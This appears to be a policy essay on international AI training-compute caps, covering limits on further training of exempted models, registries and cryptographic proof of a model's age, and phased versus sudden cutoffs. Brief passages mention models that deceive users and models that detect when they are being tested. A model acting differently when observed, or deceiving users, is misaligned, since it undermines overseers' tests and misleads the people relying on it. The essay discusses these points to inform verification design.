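When DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, post-training took only about 0.2% of the chip time. Toby Ord points out in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that reinforcement learning started from such a small base that developers could increase it 10- or 100-fold before doubling their total training compute.

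The coding company Cursor has gone much further. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with an emphasis on code and then added large-scale reinforcement learning. A Cursor vice president said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 and built on the same base, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total, according to *Model Drop* (2026). By these figures, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base for Composer 2 and almost six times as much for Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents.

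Cursor isn't a typical developer, because it started from another company's base model and wanted a model for one kind of work. Research also hasn't settled how best to split compute between training stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows, but its experiments included models with only 20 million weights. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which pre-training always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls.

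### The MIRI draft's fixed limit

The MIRI draft would limit each further training run of an older model to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training a new one. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can't stop people from using openly released weights, but can prevent large modifications because these need many chips.

A fixed limit restricts the largest models most, because they need more operations for each token of training. By the earlier approximation, 10²³ FLOP would train DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion more tokens, 3% of its original total. A model that used a trillion weights per token could train on only 17 billion more. The limit therefore reduces the benefit of rushing to train a very large base model. It would also have ruled out Cursor's approach. If Kimi K2.5 took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2 was about 10²⁵ FLOP,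 a hundred times the limit.

The limit would be harder to enforce than the main cap, though. The draft wouldn't require someone to declare sixteen H100s, which could train a downloaded model past the limit in 73 days. Exceeding the main cap with the same chips would take ten times as long.

The draft's wording also needs revision. Scher and colleagues intend the lower limit for older models, but the draft defines post-training as any run after pre-training. Read literally, it would also restrict the later training stages of new models. A small model trained before the treaty with perhaps 10²² FLOP could receive only 10²³ FLOP of further training, even though its owner could legally train a replacement from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP.

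### Counting a model's ancestors

A stricter rule would count all the compute behind a model toward the cap, including its base model, every later round of training, the models that generated its training data, and those models' own ancestors. The owner of an exempted model already above the cap could use it but never legally train it again, and nobody could legally train a new model on its output.

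Counting the compute of a model's ancestors, including models whose output it trained on, would remove most of the extra value of a large base model, but the ancestry would be very hard to trace. Recent web pages contain a lot of text written by chatbots, so almost any new model would have to count the compute of several large ones. A treaty could ignore data that provably existed before a certain date, such as September 2021, when chatbots had written much less of the web. Developers would then need another way to teach new models about later events.

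### The European Commission's one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act doesn't cap training, but the European Commission had to decide when modifying a model creates new legal duties. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the most powerful class of models. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the one-third line, according to its *General FAQ*. Composer 2, at three times its base model's training compute, would be at nine times that line.

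The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A relative limit is fair to companies that modify models of different sizes, but in a compute cap it would give companies a reason to rush to train larger models before the cap takes effect, since a base model ten times larger would be allowed ten times as much further training.

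The guideline also applies only to other companies. Anything the original developer does after the main pre-training run counts as work on the same model. If SemiAnalysis is right about OpenAI's base, the company could have argued that GPT-5 was legally the same model as GPT-4o, released in 2024, and that it therefore had until August 2027 to comply. That would be another reason OpenAI didn't hurry to launch GPT-5 before the EU deadline. The argument might have failed, since the guidelines aren't binding and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) criticises them for not clearly defining a model. A treaty that defined models this way would let developers keep releasing new products built on an exempted base.

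### Birch under the three rules

Suppose Birch, the hypothetical model finished shortly before the cutoff, took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and another company licenses it and wants to train it further. The table shows how each rule would treat four plans for doing so. The ancestry column holds for any cap below 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Further training | MIRI draft | Ancestry total | One-third guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
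| Small fine-tune, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Allowed without approval | Forbidden | No new duties |
| Larger fine-tune, 5 × 10²² | Allowed with approval | Forbidden | No new duties |
| Reinforcement learning, 2 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Forbidden | No new duties |
| Continued pre-training, 5 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, with new duties |

The reinforcement learning plan would use 2,000 times the compute allowed by the MIRI limit, but well below a third of Birch's original compute. If the practice problems were generated by Elm, an older model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ancestry total would be 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The Commission would not count the compute used to train Elm, but it would count the compute used to generate the problems, unless the problems were public.

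Inspectors would also have to agree on which parts of reinforcement learning to count. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length for every one it trains on, generation takes 20 operations for every six spent on updates. A rule that counted only updates would miss more than three quarters of these operations, even without including scoring. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data, so it would probably count discarded attempts too. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the counting rules need more precise definitions.

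### Improvements without a large run

The MIRI draft applies its limit to each run and doesn't explain how to add up successive ones. A developer could therefore try to make a large change through many small updates. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of runs above 10²² FLOP, but smaller runs don't need their approval. A cumulative limit on training each model and its derivatives after the cutoff would close most of this gap, but it would require reliable records of which weights existed at the cutoff and what their owners did to them afterwards.

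Developers could also distill an exempted model into a new one within the cap, without changing the old model's weights. Only ancestry counting addresses this directly. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent model, and it ignores public synthetic data altogether because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute more each time someone uses it, for instance by working through a problem at greater length. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing rules based on training compute and found that none imposes duties based on computing done at the time of use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that such methods could undermine laws that assume progress comes from larger pre-training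 runs.

However, the user or developer pays for this computing on every task, while a developer pays for training only once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls fast, so the expense may not deter people for long. Rivals could use the same methods with models below the cap, so the methods would add to the reward for rushing only if larger models benefited more from the extra computing.

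### The cost to safety repairs

Strict limits on further training can also stop developers from fixing dangerous faults. Under ancestry counting, Birch's owner could not retrain it even to remove a newly discovered tendency to deceive users. The MIRI limit allows modest fine-tuning, but correcting a fault that came from reinforcement learning might require a lot more reinforcement learning.

A developer can sometimes work around a fault without retraining the model, as Anthropic did with its filter for Fable. But a filter doesn't change the model itself, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

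The technical body in the MIRI draft could exempt larger repairs, although the draft's examples of exemptions include safety evaluations but not safety training. The United States or China might veto a repair if it suspected the other of disguising an upgrade as one. Inspectors would often struggle to tell the difference, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Inspectors could test the model before and after the repair, and reject any version that had become much more capable at dangerous tasks.

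A strict limit would also stop developers from postponing reinforcement learning until after the cutoff. If reinforcement learning made up 30% of a 117-day run, this riskier stage would fill the last 35 days before the deadline. A treaty could relieve this time pressure by allowing one monitored round of reinforcement learning after the cutoff, with a compute limit set in advance. However, the developer could then use the saved time to train a larger base model.

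## Proving when a model was trained

Every rule for exempted models depends on knowing which models are old. Once a treaty exempts old models, a company that secretly trains a new one has a reason to pass it off as old. The new model could also be much better than an old one trained with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP three years after the cutoff would match one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP just before it.

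Suppose that in 2030 inspectors find a very large model running in a data centre, and the owner says it is Birch. The company could try to prove three things:

- The weights existed by the cutoff date, 1 June 2029.
- Nobody has changed them since.
- They came from the training run the company declared, with the data and compute it reported.

Under a simple exemption, the company needs to prove only that the weights existed before the cutoff and have not changed since. How it trained them matters if another rule depends on it, such as one that limits further training to a share of the original compute. Training details also matter if a company says that a model it trained after the cutoff stayed within the cap.

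### Fingerprinting the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins with 185f8db3. No publicly known method can produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

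Birch's owner could use a hash as follows:

1. On 20 May 2029, the company computes the hash of Birch's weights.
2. It sends the hash, but not the weights, to a registry, which publishes it with the date.
3. In 2030, an inspector visits the company and computes the hash of the weights it is using.
4. If the hashes match, the file existed by 20 May 2029 and every weight is the same. If they differ, the company is using a different file.

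The registry's staff could enter a false date, so a company might also put the hash in a public record that nobody can easily rewrite. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes how researchers hashed their study plans and used a service called OpenTimestamps to anchor the hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three parts of the study, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the researchers' own logs show that the plans came first. An AI company that registered its model a day late would likewise have only its own logs to show that it trained the model before the cap took effect.

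A matching hash doesn't show how the company trained the model, or that the company is serving customers the same model the inspector checked. Chips could in principle report which model they are running, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects this to be difficult because AI companies' hardware and software are proprietary.

The company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that the registered model produced a particular answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one system that takes about 13 minutes to produce a proof for 2,048 tokens processed by a model with 13 billion weights. A company called Attestable reports a much faster system, which handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. Inspectors could use such proofs to check a sample of answers, though Birch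 would probably be far larger than either model.

Hashes also change when a company makes a harmless alteration, such as storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The company could repeat that conversion in front of an inspector and get the same file. Repeating permitted fine-tuning wouldn't produce the same file, because small variations in the hardware slightly change the resulting weights. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a model's family tree from weights alone, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). That could show that a model descends from Birch, but not when somebody modified it.

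### Checking the training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model, mainly to settle disputes over ownership. The developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps and records which data it used at each step. A verifier later picks a stretch of the run, loads the checkpoint at its start and repeats the training. If W is the next saved checkpoint and W′ is the verifier's result, the stretch passes when

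‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for variations in the hardware.

If Birch's run had 100,000 steps and the company saved a checkpoint every 1,000, there would be 100 stretches of 10²⁵ FLOP each. If ten were false and inspectors repeated three at random, they would have a 27% chance of finding at least one false stretch. Repeating twenty would raise the chance to about 90%, but would take a fifth as much compute as the original training. Even a single stretch would occupy 1,000 H100s for almost four months and use ten times as much compute as the MIRI draft allows for any training run, so a treaty would have to exempt the checks themselves. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute needed for each check, but 100 copies of a model with a trillion weights already take up at least 100 terabytes.

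Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers later found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), and fixing them properly would require a better understanding of how training works. Proof-of-learning is also poorly suited to a compute cap because it is designed to stop people from claiming credit for a model they didn't pay to train. A company hiding an illegal run has already paid for the training and may have plenty of compute left to conceal it.

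Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to catch developers who lie about what data a model was trained on. In their method, a hash of the training data determines the order in which the model sees it. Changing any item changes the whole order, which makes it hard to fit a false dataset to a finished run. They also found that a model briefly predicts text it has just trained on better than other text. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the text the developer says it just used, the verifier has reason to repeat that part of the run. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute.

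The method caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning that researchers had published by then, but the main experiments used a model with only 124 million weights. By the usual approximation, its training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 150 million times less than Birch's. Choi and colleagues say their tests are not provably robust and can miss small amounts of undeclared data. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't know in advance what data the model will generate. Three years later, Scher still thinks these methods need more research before inspectors can use them.

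Even a perfect record of a run doesn't prove when the run took place. Birch's owner could solve this by registering a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, about every two days over the six months of training. Hashes registered this way would also help show how far an unfinished run like Cedar had got by the cutoff.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory verify a whole run with mathematical certainty without exposing the data or weights. But proving one step of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues. At that rate, proving a 117-day run on the same hardware would take about 320 years. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving the full training of a large language model "prohibitively expensive". Their system instead proves how well a finished checkpoint does on questions that an auditor picks after the developer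 has fixed the weights. A registry could use this to record Birch's abilities at the cutoff without seeing the weights, but would learn nothing about how the company had trained it.

### Chip records and staff interviews

If inspectors could show that nobody had trained a large model since the cutoff, they would have less need to prove each model's age. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could keep a record of everything its chips do. Inspectors would check the record, partly by repeating some of the work, and the operator would have to show that the remaining chip time was too short for an illegal run. For a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the share of a year's chip time that would be enough is:

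| Illegal run | Share of the year's chip time |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.03% |

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the records would have to account for almost every hour.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest gathering this evidence from security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. They think governments could eventually rely on these tools, but expect them to remain open to circumvention until researchers solve several hard problems. Of the eight existing proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include repeating declared work to check it.

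Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A large run involves many people, and inspectors could ask them what they worked on after the cutoff. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected from offenders, as the US financial regulator does. Companies could also have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden work is going on, and keep a signed record of code changes for later inspection. A sudden improvement in a supposedly old model would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of further training, because tests of AI models are unreliable and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

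These kinds of evidence differ greatly in how much a company has to reveal:

| Evidence | What the owner reveals | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Registered hash | Almost nothing except that the file exists | How the company trained the model |
| Training record with repeated samples | Data, code and weights | What happened in the parts nobody repeated |
| Chip records and sensors | When the chips were busy, and sometimes what they ran | What happened on chips that inspectors haven't found |
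| Staff interviews | Possibly trade secrets | Anything that loyal employees conceal |

Repeating samples in a data centre that both sides trust would reduce the risk of leaks, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

### Date marks on gun magazines

The American assault weapons ban of 1994 raised the same problem, because a new large magazine can look exactly like an old one. Makers still produced large magazines after the ban, mostly for the police, and the law required them to put a serial number on each one to show that it was new. Courts had to presume that a magazine without the number was old and legal unless prosecutors proved otherwise.

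Licensed makers had good reason to comply, since they could lose their businesses if they didn't. But the rule worked only if every maker marked its magazines, because a missing mark counted in the owner's favour. There seems to be no reliable count of how many new magazines were passed off as old. Criminals kept using large magazines after the ban, but the exempted stock was big enough to explain that without fraud. Most of Colorado's county sheriffs later joined a lawsuit against a similar state law from 2013. Some called it unenforceable because they couldn't tell which magazines were legal, though they also opposed the law.

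Putting the burden of proof on the owner achieves little if officials accept weak proof. Under the 1994 US ban on large-capacity gun magazines, importers had to satisfy the government that foreign magazines dated from before the ban, but this doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle. By the end of 2000, according to Koper and colleagues, importers had permission to bring in about 47 million, ten times as many as they had actually brought in.

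The United States has a stricter rule for machine guns. Civilians can own one only if it was lawfully registered by 19 May 1986. The police don't have to work out how old an unregistered gun is, because owning it is illegal either way. The legal stock has stayed below 200,000, and a rifle that cost around a thousand dollars in the 1980s can now sell for more than $30,000. But the Justice Department's inspector general found errors in the register in 2007, and a clerical mistake can put an honest owner in legal trouble.

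The high prices suggest that reliable registration makes exempted goods more valuable by keeping new ones from competing with them. A good registry of AI models would prevent cheating after the cutoff, but it would also raise V, the value of an exempted model, and so strengthen the incentive to rush training before the cutoff.

### Treating unregistered models as new

An AI treaty could follow the machine gun rule and treat any model above the cap as new unless its hash was in the registry by the cutoff. Scher and colleagues' draft already puts a similar burden of proof on owners by requiring chips to be switched off if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing.

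Registering models would be easier than registering guns, because far fewer models would need it and a company can compute and submit a hash within hours. The registry could download and register openly released models itself.

A registry of existing models would have to close on the cutoff date. With a 30-day grace period, a company with 100,000 H100s could train a new model of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and register it as old. If the registry closed on time, inspectors who arrived months later could still check whether a model's hash had been in it at the cutoff. If governments chose a cutoff date in the past, the registry would open too late to help. AI companies can guard against this by timestamping their models now, which costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets.

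Because registering is so easy, companies would probably submit every checkpoint they had, including those from unfinished runs. The registry should therefore ask for each model's size, declared training compute and test results, and have outsiders check some of these claims while the records are recent.

A company with an unregistered model could still claim that it was trained with little enough compute to be legal, because the weights don't show how much was used. The MIRI draft would make this claim harder to sustain by requiring developers to report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. A large model with neither a report nor a registered hash would then count as illegal unless its owner could prove otherwise. Some honest owners would miss the registration deadline, so the treaty could allow appeals, but these should require independent evidence, such as a dated copy on a public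 download site, and not just the company's own logs.

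## Gradual reductions compared with a sudden cutoff

Governments need time to set up a model registry before it closes on the cutoff date, and inspectors need even longer to find and check data centres. Governments could wait until everything is in place and then ban all large runs on one day. They could instead start with a loose limit that is easy to check and tighten it as inspection improves, or start with a strict limit and relax it over time.

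### Three schedules over two years

Suppose governments publish one of these schedules and exempt every model that was legal when its owner trained it. The table shows the largest legal run at each stage:

| Months after the announcement | Sudden cap | Cap lowered in steps | Cap that starts low and rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 3 to 12 | no limit | 10²⁷ FLOP | no limit |
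| 12 to 18 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, rising to 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 18 to 24 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵, rising to 10²⁶ |
| Strongest reason to rush | just before month 12 | just before months 3 and 12 | just before month 12, but much weaker |

The rising cap grows tenfold a year, or about 0.6% a day. Rivals catch up with an exempted model because each year they may use ten times as much compute and, at the MIRI draft's rate of progress, need only a third as much to match it. A model trained with E FLOP therefore stays ahead of a cap that starts at K for log₃₀(E / K) years, rather than the log₃(E / K) years given by the earlier formula.

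For a developer with 100,000 H100s, a lead worth $2 billion a year and a $3 billion cost of hurrying, the schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Largest run before month 12 | Lead | Value of the lead | Chance of rollback that would prevent a rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.2 years | $10.5 billion | 71% |
| Steps | 10²⁷ | 4.2 years | $8.4 billion | 64% |
| Rising | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 years | $3.4 billion | 11% |

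Gradual reductions help only a little, because a developer that knows the whole schedule will plan for the final cap. A model of 10²⁷ FLOP finished in month 12 has the same lead whether the cap then drops straight to 10²⁵ or stays at 10²⁶ for six months, since no legal model could match it during those six months. The developers racing to train before the last step, in month 18, would mainly be those that had missed the earlier chances. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still be worth something to them, but it would produce a weaker model than their rivals already had.

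The rising cap discourages a rush far more, but it passes 10²⁷ FLOP two years after it takes effect, so it only delays large models. A slower rise would delay them longer and make exempted models more valuable. If the cap only doubled each year, the lead in the table would be 3.2 years. A cap that rises a little every day also has no end date for developers to prepare for, which could prevent a burst of training like the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961. Governments could let a neutral board of experts lower the cap quickly if someone found a much more efficient way to train.

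Even a sudden cap would probably need later reductions. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, governments would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level over two years just to keep the largest legal models from improving. Developers would have some reason to finish training runs before each cut.

### The case for starting with a loose limit

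Gradual reductions start with a high cap, which inspectors can enforce sooner than a low one because they need to check only the largest sites. Companies might also accept a first step that affects them little, and they would have time to plan for the later ones.

But during the first step, developers can legally train models that the final cap would forbid. Between months 3 and 12, each developer with 100,000 H100s could complete two runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Long notice also gives them time to prepare bigger runs, as it did for American weapons laboratories before the 150-kiloton limit of 1976. And each later step gives companies another chance to lobby for a delay.

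### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

The ozone treaties began with mild limits, and governments then made them much stricter. These were the limits on rich countries' use of the main CFCs, as a share of their use in 1986:

| Agreed in | Limits |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

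The Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, would have let rich countries keep using half as much CFC as before. Governments later brought in a complete ban, with a few exemptions, as evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew and companies developed substitutes. They might not have been able to agree on that ban at the start.

There is little sign of a rush to produce CFCs before the later cuts. By 1990, output of the two main CFCs was already far below what the freeze allowed, and it kept falling every year until the ban. Companies stored CFCs to service old equipment, but those stocks had to come from shrinking production.

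The United States also discouraged stockpiling by taxing CFCs by the pound from January 1990, including stocks that companies already held for sale. A similar charge on exempted AI models would reduce V, the value of having one, without forcing anyone to withdraw a model.

### Stockpiling before the EU's cuts in HFCs

The EU had more trouble with HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs. A regulation adopted in April 2014 limited sales from January 2015, weighting each gas by its effect on the climate.

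| Period | Limit, as a share of average sales in 2009–2012 | What importers and distributors did beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100% | Raised bulk HFC imports by about 90% in 2014 |
| 2016–2017 | 93% | Cut bulk imports of fluorinated gases by 40% in 2015 |
| 2018–2020 | 63% | Raised bulk HFC imports by 16% in 2017 |

In 2014, HFC imports into the EU reached 122,781 tonnes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs*. IISD reported that EU sales of all fluorinated gases rose by 61%, mostly because of stockpiling. Sales that year didn't count towards later quotas, so importers were not competing for a larger allowance. The first limit also didn't require a cut from the earlier average. Importers seem to have been preparing for the later reductions, and AI developers might similarly respond to the final limit in a schedule before the first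 one takes effect.

The stockpile weakened the policy's effect for about two years. HFC supply fell by 29% in 2015, but bulk supply was still nearly 12% higher than in 2013, according to Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%*. The European Commission's *The availability of hydrofluorocarbons on the Union market* (2020) explains that the stored gas kept prices low in 2015 and 2016, which may have delayed the switch to less harmful alternatives.

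Before the large cut of 2018, the existing quotas limited a second rush. The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2018* (2018) shows that companies sold only 0.4% less than the limit in 2017, compared with 4% to 6% less in earlier years. Imports rose much less than in 2014. Distributors still hoarded what they could get, and those in Poland stored four times the country's annual use. The European Commission gives no comparable figure for the whole EU.

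Some companies that stockpiled HFCs misjudged the market, as American gun makers did in 1994. Kleinschmidt, Gschrey and Barrault (2020) report in *HFC availability on the EU market* that companies bought HFCs at already high prices because they expected further increases. Prices peaked in early 2018 at 6 to 13 times their original level and then fell, partly because so many companies had stocked up. Despite the stockpiling, the EU's HFC supply, measured by climate effect, fell by 37% between 2015 and 2018.

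A rush to train before the first compute limit would do more lasting damage than stockpiling gas, because a stock of gas runs out while an exempted AI model can stay in use indefinitely. The quotas' effect is a closer parallel. Once a first compute limit is in force, developers rushing to train before a stricter one can use only as much compute as the first allows. Governments would therefore do better to impose a loose cap immediately and tighten it later than to announce a strict one a year ahead.

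### Registering chips in stages

Governments could phase in inspections too. The MIRI draft gives them 120 days to register all clusters above sixteen H100s, but Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with the largest sites. Owners would have to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that.

This order lets inspectors start with the sites that are easiest to find and most dangerous. Any cluster still waiting to register after day 10 would need at least 117 days to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and any still waiting after day 40 would need more than three years.

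Staggered deadlines give a government more time to hide chips or set up secret data centres. It could also split a large cluster into several smaller ones to get a later deadline, although the draft forbids breaking up clusters to avoid registration. Requiring owners to report all their chips on the first day, and staggering only the inspections, would make evasion harder.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

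Slow schedules also give chips time to accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how this could undermine a pause that two rival countries have already begun. Each country worries that the other is secretly continuing. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to discover the secret project and respond.

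In the model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. This gives the leader less time to respond, even though neither country's known AI systems have improved.

Gan then asks whether inspections could still deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time. If p is the chance that inspectors discover the project in time, cheating doesn't pay when

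3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

So p must be at least 32%. As the response time shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive and expensive inspection. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on it, because that is all it gains from pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough inspection to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
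| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. In this example, the two countries can sustain cooperation until then but not afterwards.

That date depends on assumed inputs, so it is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, and took the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Halving the cost of inspection moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. The months are counted from when both countries have stopped, not from when they announce the pause.

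The mechanism is more believable than the date. Gan doesn't model a cap that tightens in steps, but if computing power grew at the same rate during a two-year phase-in, it would be sixteen times greater by the end. A secret project could then move faster from the first day of the strictest limit. Limiting the supply of new chips would slow that growth. Gan also suggests restarting development earlier, which a rising cap would do gradually.

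### The cost of waiting

Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait. Chips could spread to too many places to track, or better methods could let people train dangerous models on small clusters. A company could also create a dangerous model and be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. Governments could reverse some developments, such as a refusal to allow inspections, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

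The effect of a gradual schedule depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose governments take two years to lower a cap to 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest legal run would then match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today at the slowest rate, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the fastest, which is above every proposed cap.

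Governments would have to weigh this drawback against the greater ease of getting consent. In the earlier example of a last round, raising the chance of adoption from 40% to 60% was worth losing up to a third of the cap's benefit. If each extra month of a gradual schedule carried a 2% chance of producing a model that made the cap useless, the expected loss would reach a third after about 20 months. The 2% is invented, because nobody has a reliable figure. Barnett acknowledges that there is no clear point of no return and takes this as a reason to act early, but it also means that nobody can show that a particular delay would be fatal.

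A long phase-in would also give governments time to act before the cap takes full effect. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips to hide some AI capabilities from inspectors.

Governments can do much of the slow work before they announce a cap. Barnett recommends that they start tracking chips now, require new ones to report their location, and pay for research into monitoring what chips are doing. They could then leave less time between announcing a cap and enforcing it.
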